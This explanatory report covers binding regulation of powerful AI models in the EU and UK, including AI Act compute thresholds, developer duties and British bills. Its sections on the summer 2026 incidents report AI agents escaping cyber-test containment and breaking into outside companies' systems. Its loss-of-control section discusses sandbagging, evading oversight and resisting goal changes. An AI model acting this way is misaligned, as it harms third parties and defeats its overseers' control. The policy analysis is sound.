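# Binding regulation of the most powerful AI models in the UK and the EU

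## What does it mean to regulate the most powerful AI models, and who makes the rules?

Binding regulation of AI models places legal duties on the companies that develop them, with penalties for failing to meet those duties. The European Union has such rules in its AI Act, a 2024 law that also covers many other kinds of artificial intelligence. The Act's duties on model developers began to apply in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to investigate those developers, order them to make changes and fine them, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

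The United Kingdom has no equivalent. In 2024 the Labour government promised a law on the most powerful models, but it had released no draft by June 2026, according to *Part 1* (2026), a guide to British AI rules by the law firm RPC. More than 125 parliamentarians now support ControlAI's call for "binding regulations on the most powerful AI", according to Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who is one of them. ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns against developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in most fields.

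### Regulating a model and regulating its uses

Most existing rules on AI govern how people use it, which is known as use-level regulation. For example, data protection law limits the decisions that software may make about people on its own. If a British employer lets software reject job applicants, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, enforces those limits against the employer, whichever company built the underlying model. A government white paper made this the general British approach in March 2023. According to RPC, the paper set out five broad principles, left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields and created no new regulator for AI.

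Model-level regulation starts by placing duties on the developer. Under the AI Act, the developer of one of the most capable models must test it, reduce the serious risks the tests reveal and report serious incidents. These duties apply whether the customers are hospitals, banks or hobbyists. Some of the work must happen before release, when the developer can still change or withhold the model, and some continues for as long as the model is on the market.

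The EU's AI Act places duties on model developers and also sets rules for particular uses of AI. Soares describes one of these rules, which began to apply in August 2026 and requires organisations that publish AI-generated content to label it, with some exceptions. Unlike the EU, the UK has not added rules for models to its rules for uses.

Supporters of the British approach point out that harm depends on the setting. The same model can summarise a novel or recommend a drug dose, and a medicines regulator understands the second task far better than an official who sees only the model. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, also wrote that the UK already regulates AI through a range of existing rules, in an answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). That is a fair description of hiring, medicine or broadcasting,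 but a weaker answer about the companies that develop the models. Thousands of products can be built on one model, a flaw in it passes to all of them, and the businesses that buy access usually cannot inspect it. Some dangers also arise inside the developer's own laboratory, before the model has any use for a sector regulator to examine.

### Powerful models, promises and risks

The EU's AI Act uses the term *general-purpose AI model* for a model that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It classes the most capable of these as *models with systemic risk* and places extra safety duties on their providers. British politicians speak of *frontier models*, meaning models at or near the limit of current capability. UK law does not define this term, so any British statute regulating frontier models would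 have to define it.

Lawmakers need a way to tell powerful models from ordinary ones, ideally before anyone has seen what they can do. They usually use *training compute*, the total arithmetic that goes into training a model, as a proxy. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Engineers often estimate the total by multiplying six by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute appeals to legislators largely because developers can estimate it before training starts. The AI Act uses it as one marker of the most capable models, although it only loosely predicts what a model can do.

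The UK's arrangements for frontier models rest on *voluntary commitments*, which are promises that a company can withdraw. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models by agreement with their developers and has no statutory powers. Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, reported that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, decided not to submit a model called Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release. No UK law required it to submit the model. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. No UK law requires companies to comply, and one that ignored his request would not be fined, though it would face embarrassment and perhaps a less friendly government. Burnham also proposed a "Manchester Compact",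 an international agreement on AI safety that he hopes to reach during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

Arguments for going further draw on several kinds of danger, which politicians often conflate. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. This may do little harm, for example if a system escapes its operators' control only for an afternoon. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of very large-scale death or damage from which humanity could still recover. It does not depend on loss of control, since a terrorist group could use an obedient model to cause a catastrophe. *Extinction risk* is the risk that AI causes the death of all humans.

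In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one peer urged ministers to recognise publicly that superintelligence "poses an extinction threat to humanity" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). AISI made a narrower claim in a letter to the Prime Minister on 29 November. It said that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but that it remains highly uncertain whether AI systems could ever develop more capable successors without human involvement, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. A reader can accept all of this and still doubt that superintelligence threatens extinction. For the same reason, the extensive evidence of poor control from the summer of 2026 is not automatically evidence about extinction.

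### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers on their own) broke out of a cyber security test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents regained unintended access to the internet on 8 July. From 11 July they ran commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three Claude models had accessed the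 systems of three organisations without authorisation, as early as April. On 5 August Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a test (Reuters, 2026). Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, according to a news report that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog.

The incidents had different causes. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, had left them connected. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Anthropic considers its own cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment,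 meaning the fit between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions. The behaviour of Claude Opus 4.7 counts against this assessment, which is a company's judgement of its own product. The model recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but never stopped for that reason.

The OpenAI case is the strongest evidence of loss of control among these incidents, because the agents defeated barriers that engineers had built to contain them and the company took more than a week to connect its own models with the break-in. The damage in all the incidents was limited and not close to catastrophic. OpenAI reports that the agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, and the worst of Anthropic's incidents exposed several hundred rows of a company's database.

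The setting of the break-ins matters to lawmakers as much as the damage, because they happened while the companies were testing their models. Rules about hiring or medical software therefore did not apply, although the ordinary law on hacking and data protection might. A law that applied only once a company released a model would also not have covered the main model in the OpenAI case. Defenders of voluntary arrangements can fairly reply that Anthropic searched its records and published the results without being ordered to by a regulator. But the earliest of its incidents had by then gone unreported for about three months, and neither of the two victims it managed to reach had noticed anything.

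### How the EU makes law

The Commission drafts EU legislation and, with few exceptions, is the only institution that can propose it. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, then amend the proposal and have to agree on a single text, so either can block it.

Parliament and Council may adopt a directive, which requires each country to pass its own law, or a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The AI Act is a regulation, so a developer faces the same rules in Dublin and Warsaw, and no national parliament has to act before its duties take effect. A regulation may not apply in full until years after it is adopted. Parliament and Council adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation on the security of digital products, in 2024, but companies need not comply with it in full until 11 December 2027, according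 to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The AI Act has also taken effect in stages, so its duties on model developers existed for a year before the Commission could penalise anyone for ignoring them.

Because technical details go out of date faster than legislation, Parliament and Council can authorise the Commission to supplement or adjust parts of a regulation through *delegated acts*. These bind companies just as the regulation does, but they cannot change the regulation's essential elements, and Parliament or Council can object to one before it takes effect. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust, among other things, the compute figure that helps to identify the most capable models this way.

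The EU's *code of practice* for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary. It sets out practical steps a developer can take to show that it meets the Act's duties. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta has not signed. Meta must still comply with the Act and satisfy the Commission by some other route.

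### How the UK makes law

In Britain, new regulatory duties on AI companies can come only from an Act of Parliament that is in force or from *secondary legislation*, the detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an Act. Other documents in the British debate can influence the law but do not bind companies.

Most Acts begin as *government bills*, which ministers introduce. In each House, a bill has a formal first reading, a second reading where members debate its principle, committee and report stages where they change its wording, and a third reading. The Commons and Lords then settle their differences, and Royal Assent turns the bill into an Act. This takes time even when the government controls the timetable. For example, ministers introduced the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) on 12 November 2025. The Commons passed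 it on 16 June 2026, and the Lords began their committee stage on 1 September.

An *amendment* changes a bill before it becomes law. Any member of the House considering the bill can propose one, but its chances of passing depend heavily on who proposes it. Members of the Lords proposed amendments to the cyber security bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Cabinet Office publicly rejected this "kill switch", which Mondaq (2026) judged had sharply reduced its chances. On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment about AI-related cyber incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The Lords have since added a clause on AI agents to the bill, and MPs have debated it. Miller, the technology chief of a security firm, writes in the opinion article *Cyber security* that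 many observers trace that clause to the Hugging Face break-in.

Even if that bill becomes an Act, part of its effect on AI will depend on secondary legislation, which the government plans to write after consulting industry. Parliament can approve or reject such rules but can rarely amend them. This lets ministers act faster and more flexibly, as delegated acts do for the Commission, but gives legislators less say over the details.

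An MP or peer who is not a minister can introduce a *private member's bill*. If passed, it would bind companies like any other Act, but few pass because Parliament sets aside little time for them (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). In September 2026, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. The government will not support it but is "exploring" narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). An earlier bill from the Conservative peer Lord Holmes had its first reading on 4 March 2025 (UK Parliament, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*) and went no further before the parliamentary session ended in 2026. Private members' bills lapse at the end of a session, whereas the government carried its cyber security bill over into the new one.

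*Select committees*, small groups of members who investigate a subject and question ministers, publish reports with recommendations. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws its members from both Houses, called for a new AI bill. By convention the government replies to such reports, but it does not have to follow their recommendations.

### Legal status in early December 2026

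| Law or proposal | Legal status |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act: duties on developers of general-purpose models | Binding; the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary; in use since 2025 |
| UK government bill on the most powerful models, promised in 2024 | No bill before Parliament |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with its AI clause | Government bill; before Parliament and not yet law |
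| Lords "kill switch" amendments to the cyber security bill | Not law; the government opposes them |
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Private member's bill; second reading listed for 13 November 2026; no government support; not law |
| UK Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill of 2025 | Private member's bill; lapsed after first reading |
| "Manchester Compact" on AI safety | The Prime Minister's proposal for an international agreement; not binding |

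## Which models count as the most powerful?

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to developers whose models are as capable as the most advanced available. Capability is hard to measure, so the Act presumes it for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can contest that presumption, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model trained with less compute. The proposed British wordings refer to a "handful of companies" or to the damage a superintelligent system could do, and the same model can be classified differently under them than under the Act.

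### How the EU sorts models

To count as a general-purpose AI model under Article 3 of the AI Act, a model must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of tasks competently. Article 3 sets no measurable threshold for this, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a simpler indicator. A model normally counts if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. Training a model with one billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about that much compute.

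The guidelines allow exceptions above and below the threshold of 10²³ FLOP. A model that produces text and was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose if all it does well is transcribe speech. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it handles a wide range of tasks. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so developers have good reason to follow them.

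The extra safety duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 3 ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many users or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The harm must also be able to spread widely through products that companies build on the model.

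A definition that refers to the most advanced models sets a higher bar as models improve, and the European Commission says it does not have a fixed level of capability in mind. A new model with the abilities of 2024's leaders might therefore fall outside the category in 2027. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, gives one reason for this approach, which is that society may adapt to increasingly advanced models. That is plausible for AI-written spam but less convincing for help with making a biological weapon, because such help does not become safer when another model gives better help.

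### The 10²⁵ threshold in numbers

By the approximation from the previous section (six times parameters times training tokens), training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is well over the threshold, so the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on the same text takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10% below the threshold, so the presumption does not apply.

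A model's total parameter count can overstate its training compute, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Engineers count only those parameters when they estimate compute. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion at a time, its training would take about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and it would fall below the threshold too.

Compute used outside the first large training run also counts towards the threshold. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes compute used to generate artificial training data and for fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model). A developer close to the threshold must therefore keep counting after the first run ends.

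### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the model's total training compute before the main training run begins, because they have to reserve computing capacity in advance. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method used. The Commission can therefore learn of a model months before anyone uses it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute use, since later training may take the model above it.

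A provider may argue in its notification that the model does not belong in the category despite its compute. It can submit benchmark results, or forecast results if training is not finished. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the case is easier to make for a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP than for one trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵.

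A provider cannot avoid classification by adding safeguards. If a company trains its model to refuse questions about weapons, the Commission treats the refusals as risk management, and the model stays in the category. This is sensible because safeguards can fail and somebody has to keep checking them.

The provider must keep meeting the extra duties while the Commission considers its arguments against the presumption, even if the presumption turns out to be mistaken. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts later change substantially.

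### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model that has not crossed 10²⁵ FLOP, if it has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The panel's members took up their posts in June 2026 and first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

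*Annex XIII* of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the criteria for designation. They include the size of the model and its training data, the compute used to train it, its results in capability tests, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can therefore consider much that compute alone doesn't measure. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

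The weakness of designation is that the Commission has to find the model first. The developer of a dangerous model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP has no duty to notify anyone. The Commission could use a delegated act to add benchmarks to the Act and require developers to report models that reach certain scores. Until it does, only two things trigger notification under the guidelines: using a certain amount of compute to train a model, or using a certain amount to modify another company's model.

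### Modified models

Thousands of companies adapt models that others have built, and the European Commission did not want to treat each of them as a new developer. Its *General FAQ* explains that a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, the company has to document only the changes and the new training data.

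For the model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵. But many developers keep their compute figures secret. If the original model has systemic risk and a company cannot find out or estimate its compute, the company uses a third of 10²⁵ instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. A company that used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its changes would then count as a provider if the original developer had kept its figure secret, but not if the developer had published it.

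The one-third rule exempts almost everyone who adapts a model, as intended. But it is a poor measure of danger, because a short round of fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, using a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. To deal with such a model, the Commission would have to rely on the original developer's duties or on rules for particular uses of AI.

### Models that stay in the laboratory

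The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This matters for the break-in at Hugging Face, which came mainly from an unreleased research model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that it is unclear how enforcement applies to the incident, because the Act generally exempts testing before release.

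The European Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, so a company that plans to sell a model has to assess its risks during development. The Commission also counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, if they are essential to a service for others or affect the rights of people in the EU. A model used only for experiments may still be excluded from the rules entirely, however capable it is.

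### How many models cross the line?

*Models over 1e25 FLOP*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, lists 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the threshold. That count appears to date from mid-2025, so the number is higher now. The count is also approximate, because Epoch AI infers a model's compute from its benchmark results when the developer publishes no details.

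*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. If the number grows steadily from Epoch AI's figure to that range, it would be very roughly 55 to 85 at the end of 2026. This estimate interpolates between two sources that may count models differently, and some of the models may not be on sale in the EU. It still suggests the category has outgrown the "handful of companies" the Commission described in 2024.

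Growth on this scale has led to pressure for a higher threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the Commission planned to brief national governments on an update. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who often warns about the technology's dangers, also supported a revision and a way for developers to rebut the classification.

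According to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review, while new criteria for systemic risk had lower priority. By April the Commission had still not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

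The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official online copy of the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP. Parliament and Council had just amended other parts of the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, but they left this figure unchanged. No draft of a new figure appears to have followed. Under Article 51 the Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, so further delay will become harder to defend as the number of models grows. If the threshold rose tenfold to 10²⁶, the presumption would no longer apply to the 400-billion-parameter model in the example.

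### Three British wordings

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Voters could tell from this that the law would leave most businesses alone. But the phrase is incomplete as a legal test, because a bill would also have to specify how to measure a model's power and how many companies make a handful.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system as one that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition depends on what a system could do to the state rather than how it was built, and the bill contains no FLOP figure.

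The definition may be broader than its drafters intended. "Circumvent" is much weaker than "neutralise", and the draft does not say whether a system has to defeat all four authorities or only one. A prosecutor could argue that a hacking program qualifies if it evades the police and damages national infrastructure, though few people would call such a program superintelligent.

The draft also defines several kinds of *precursor*, a resource or input that could contribute materially to building superintelligence, so that the law can apply earlier. Computing capacity is one. Others are skills that an AI system can exercise without meaningful human direction:

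- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- acquiring money on a scale that would buy infrastructure or services
- developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons

The draft also treats the automation of AI research as a precursor. It sets no level at which a skill becomes dangerous. Its restrictions apply to "material" improvements, which it defines as those a qualified expert would consider a meaningful increase in the system's ability.

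Sobel's "kill switch" amendment to the cyber security bill has its own definition of superintelligence. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the definition covers systems able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The word "and" suggests that a system must be able to do all three. A court could assess whether a system had escaped oversight but would struggle to decide whether it could "upend international stability". This vagueness matters less than in the ban bill, because the minister could order a shutdown only in an emergency and nobody would go to prison for building a system that met the definition.

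### One model under each definition

Suppose a 90-person company in Leeds trains a model with 400 billion parameters and sells it in Britain and the EU. The model can break into poorly defended computer networks without human help, but in most other respects it is well behind the leading models.

| Definition | What decides the answer | Does it cover the Leeds model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | Capabilities equal to the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, unless the company rebuts the presumption |
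| Labour's 2024 wording | Being one of the "handful of companies" | Probably not |
| Superintelligence bill: main definition | Ability to damage UK security by defeating the authorities | Probably not, though a prosecutor could try |
| Superintelligence bill: precursor skill | Ability to break into systems independently | Yes |
| "Kill switch" amendment | Ability to do all three things in its definition | No |

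The company has a reasonable case for rebuttal in the EU because its model trails the leaders, though the model's hacking ability would weaken that case. Under the British bill, the model's poor performance on other tasks does not help the company, because hacking ability is what matters.

Now suppose the company trains a model with 100 billion parameters from scratch on the same text, and the model hacks just as well. The EU's presumption no longer applies, so the extra duties don't apply unless the Commission designates the model. The answers under all the British wordings stay the same. If Google had built the larger model, only the answer under Labour's wording would change.

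### Why lawmakers start with compute

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" but defends it on practical grounds. A developer can calculate it without first deciding what makes a model dangerous, and a small company can usually see at once that it is far below the threshold. Epoch AI considers compute a useful proxy because models trained with more of it tend to do better on benchmarks.

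Supporters therefore defend the compute threshold as a first filter that identifies the few developers worth examining closely, with rebuttal and designation available to correct its mistakes. This is a good argument for having a threshold. But how well the filter works depends on how often it is wrong, and several developments in AI have made mistakes more likely.

One of them is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers use it heavily to improve performance in programming and mathematics. The usual approximation leaves out this compute because it is applied only to the training text. The 100-billion-parameter model in the example is 10²⁴ FLOP short of the threshold. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter and training on it about six, so generating and training on 1.25 trillion tokens would take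 the model over. The Act does count this compute, but outsiders can estimate the size of a training text more easily than the amount of reinforcement learning that followed.

The Act's total leaves out *inference compute*, the computing power a model uses when people run it. A company can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it work for longer, or by running many copies and choosing the best result. A model below 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore match one above it on some tasks. Defenders of the threshold can reply that the user has to pay for the extra compute on every task, which limits how many people can afford it. That limit is a better safeguard against mass misuse than against misuse by a government or a wealthy criminal group.

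*Distillation* trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, which passes on much of the larger model's ability at lower cost. If one company makes both, the Commission regards them as the same model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, likewise notes that smaller variants still count as general-purpose if the larger model did. This leaves a gap when a rival company collects the answers through ordinary paid access. Its compute total would include its own training, but probably not the compute used to train the larger model, so its product could stay below the threshold.

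Training methods also become more efficient, which is an argument for a lower threshold. If improvements halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would take 9 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which is below the current threshold of 10²⁵. At the same time, computing power gets cheaper, so more companies with unremarkable models cross 10²⁵. France and Germany argue for a higher threshold for this reason.

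A regulator who wants to supervise the leading developers should raise the compute threshold as the field advances, while one who wants to find every model that could help with a biological attack should lower it. The AI Act's definition fits the first goal better because it refers to the most advanced models. Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that would rise automatically, covering models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They expect it to cover about 14 to 16 new models a year, while the number of new models above a fixed threshold keeps growing.

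### Capability, company size and outcome

A capability threshold would address the danger directly. For example, a law could cover any model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, regardless of its compute. The law would apply even if the model gained that ability through reinforcement learning, distillation or better training methods.

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is hard to prove that a model lacks one. When a test finds nothing, the testers may have prompted the model poorly or given it too few tools, or the model may have detected the test and behaved differently. Users also discover abilities after release that nobody had looked for. Before training, the developer has only forecasts based on smaller models. These can predict average benchmark scores fairly well, but a particular skill may appear earlier than expected.

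A law that classifies models by capability could therefore apply too late, and it would give developers a reason not to test their models. A compute threshold avoids this incentive because developers cannot lower the compute figure by testing less. The strongest arrangement uses compute to decide which developers must test and the test results to decide what happens next. The AI Act provides the legal basis for this, but the Commission has not yet written the benchmarks that would give capability more weight in classification.

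Company size is the easiest of the four to check, since revenue appears in audited accounts. A size threshold protects start-ups from costs that only large firms can bear, and it fits Labour's promise to regulate a handful of companies. But it would miss the Leeds company, where 90 people can build a model that breaks into networks. Size works better when combined with another test. For example, California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies its fullest duties to developers that have both used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and earned annual revenue above $500 million.

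Definitions based on outcomes most closely match the harms their supporters fear, and no improvement in training methods can make them obsolete. They are also the hardest to apply in time to prevent harm, because a court could be sure that a system can defeat the British state only after it had done so. Before then, prosecutors would have to rely on experts who disagree about whether such a system is possible.

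ControlAI proposes acting on precursors, such as hacking skill, long before superintelligence exists. This makes the bill more practical, but it also makes the bill rely heavily on capability tests, which bring problems of proof. The bill also needs a quantity that officials can count. Its draft requires the Secretary of State to list computing capacity as a precursor resource, and would require large suppliers to record who uses it.

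## What must developers of these models do under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act places four main duties on the provider of any general-purpose model and four more on the provider of a model with systemic risk. It states all eight in general terms, and most of the practical detail about the extra four is in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice. Companies that follow the chapter decide how much risk they will accept, test each model against that limit and send the results to the *AI Office*, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers. They do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model.

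### Duties on every provider

Article 53 deals mainly with information. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, an official online copy, a provider must:

- document how it trained and tested the model, and give the documents to the AI Office or national authorities on request
- explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
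- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content

A company that makes medical software can use this information to find out where a model performs badly. But a provider could meet all four duties with a dangerous model, as long as it documented the model properly.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 requires the provider to act on the dangers as well. The text is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, part of an online guide to the Act by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also:

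- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to make it behave harmfully
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- ensure "an adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

The Code replaces words open to dispute, such as "adequate" and "undue", with specific steps. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, consider the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

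Signing the Code does not guarantee that a company complies with the Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that a company gains a legal presumption of compliance only by following *harmonised standards*, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* expects these standards in August 2027 or later, so for now companies must use the Code or defend their own methods.

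### Writing the safety framework

Suppose the 90-person company in Leeds signs the Code and begins work on another 400-billion-parameter model with the same strengths and weaknesses as the first. It notifies the Commission on 4 January 2027 that the model will cross the compute threshold, and plans to start selling the model in the EU on 1 July.

The company first needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document explaining how it will manage systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web copy of the Code's text, gives two deadlines: four weeks after notification and two weeks before release. The company has to meet both, so it must approve its framework by 1 February. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

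The framework sets out when the company will run quick tests during training, for example each time it has used another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It describes the company's risk levels and the protections it will add at each one. It also gives the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. After release, the company reviews the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if something such as a serious incident gives it reason to doubt the framework.

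### Identifying the risks

Before release, the company has to work through a full risk assessment. It starts with a broad list that includes major accidents, damage to democratic processes and concentration of power, and decides which of these risks are systemic for its model. It has no such choice about the four risks in Appendix 1.4 of the Code, which every signatory must assess:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear* risks arise if a model makes attacks with such weapons much easier, or makes attacks or accidents much worse.
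- *Loss of control* may arise, for example, from a model that deceives people, seeks power or creates other AI systems on its own.
- *Cyber offence* covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, for example when a model finds software flaws automatically.
- *Harmful manipulation* covers the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

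The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also mentions threats to fundamental rights in describing providers' duties. The Code puts those threats on the broad list, so a signatory must consider them but may conclude that they are not systemic for its model.

The company then writes scenarios for each risk it has identified. For cyber offence, one scenario might be that five criminals use the model to attack 200 hospitals in a weekend. These scenarios make the later tests more useful because the testers know which skills and tools to look for.

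### Assessing loss of control

Loss of control is probably the hardest of the four risks to assess, because the danger depends partly on what a model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk for the company to consider. Some are abilities, such as working without supervision, copying itself, automating AI research, evading oversight and recognising when it is being tested. Others are *propensities*, or ways a model tends to behave, such as resisting changes to its goals, colluding with other models and disregarding legal duties that would apply to a person in its position.

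A model may be able to break out of a test but never try, so the company needs evidence about both ability and propensity. In the incidents of summer 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but continued, which is evidence about its propensities as well as its hacking skill.

The Code requires signatories to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on tests). They must also run open-ended tests for behaviour that nobody predicted. The Leeds company could give its model a long programming task inside a sealed network, leave a flaw in the barrier and see whether the model exploits it.

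Suppose the model does so in 3 of 100 runs. If customers ran a million similar tasks and the rate stayed the same, it would happen 30,000 times. The real rate could be lower, because the engineers designed the test to elicit this behaviour, or higher, because the model might have avoided it whenever it detected that it was being tested. No standard method, in the Code or elsewhere, turns such results into a probability that people lose control.

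### Analysing the risks

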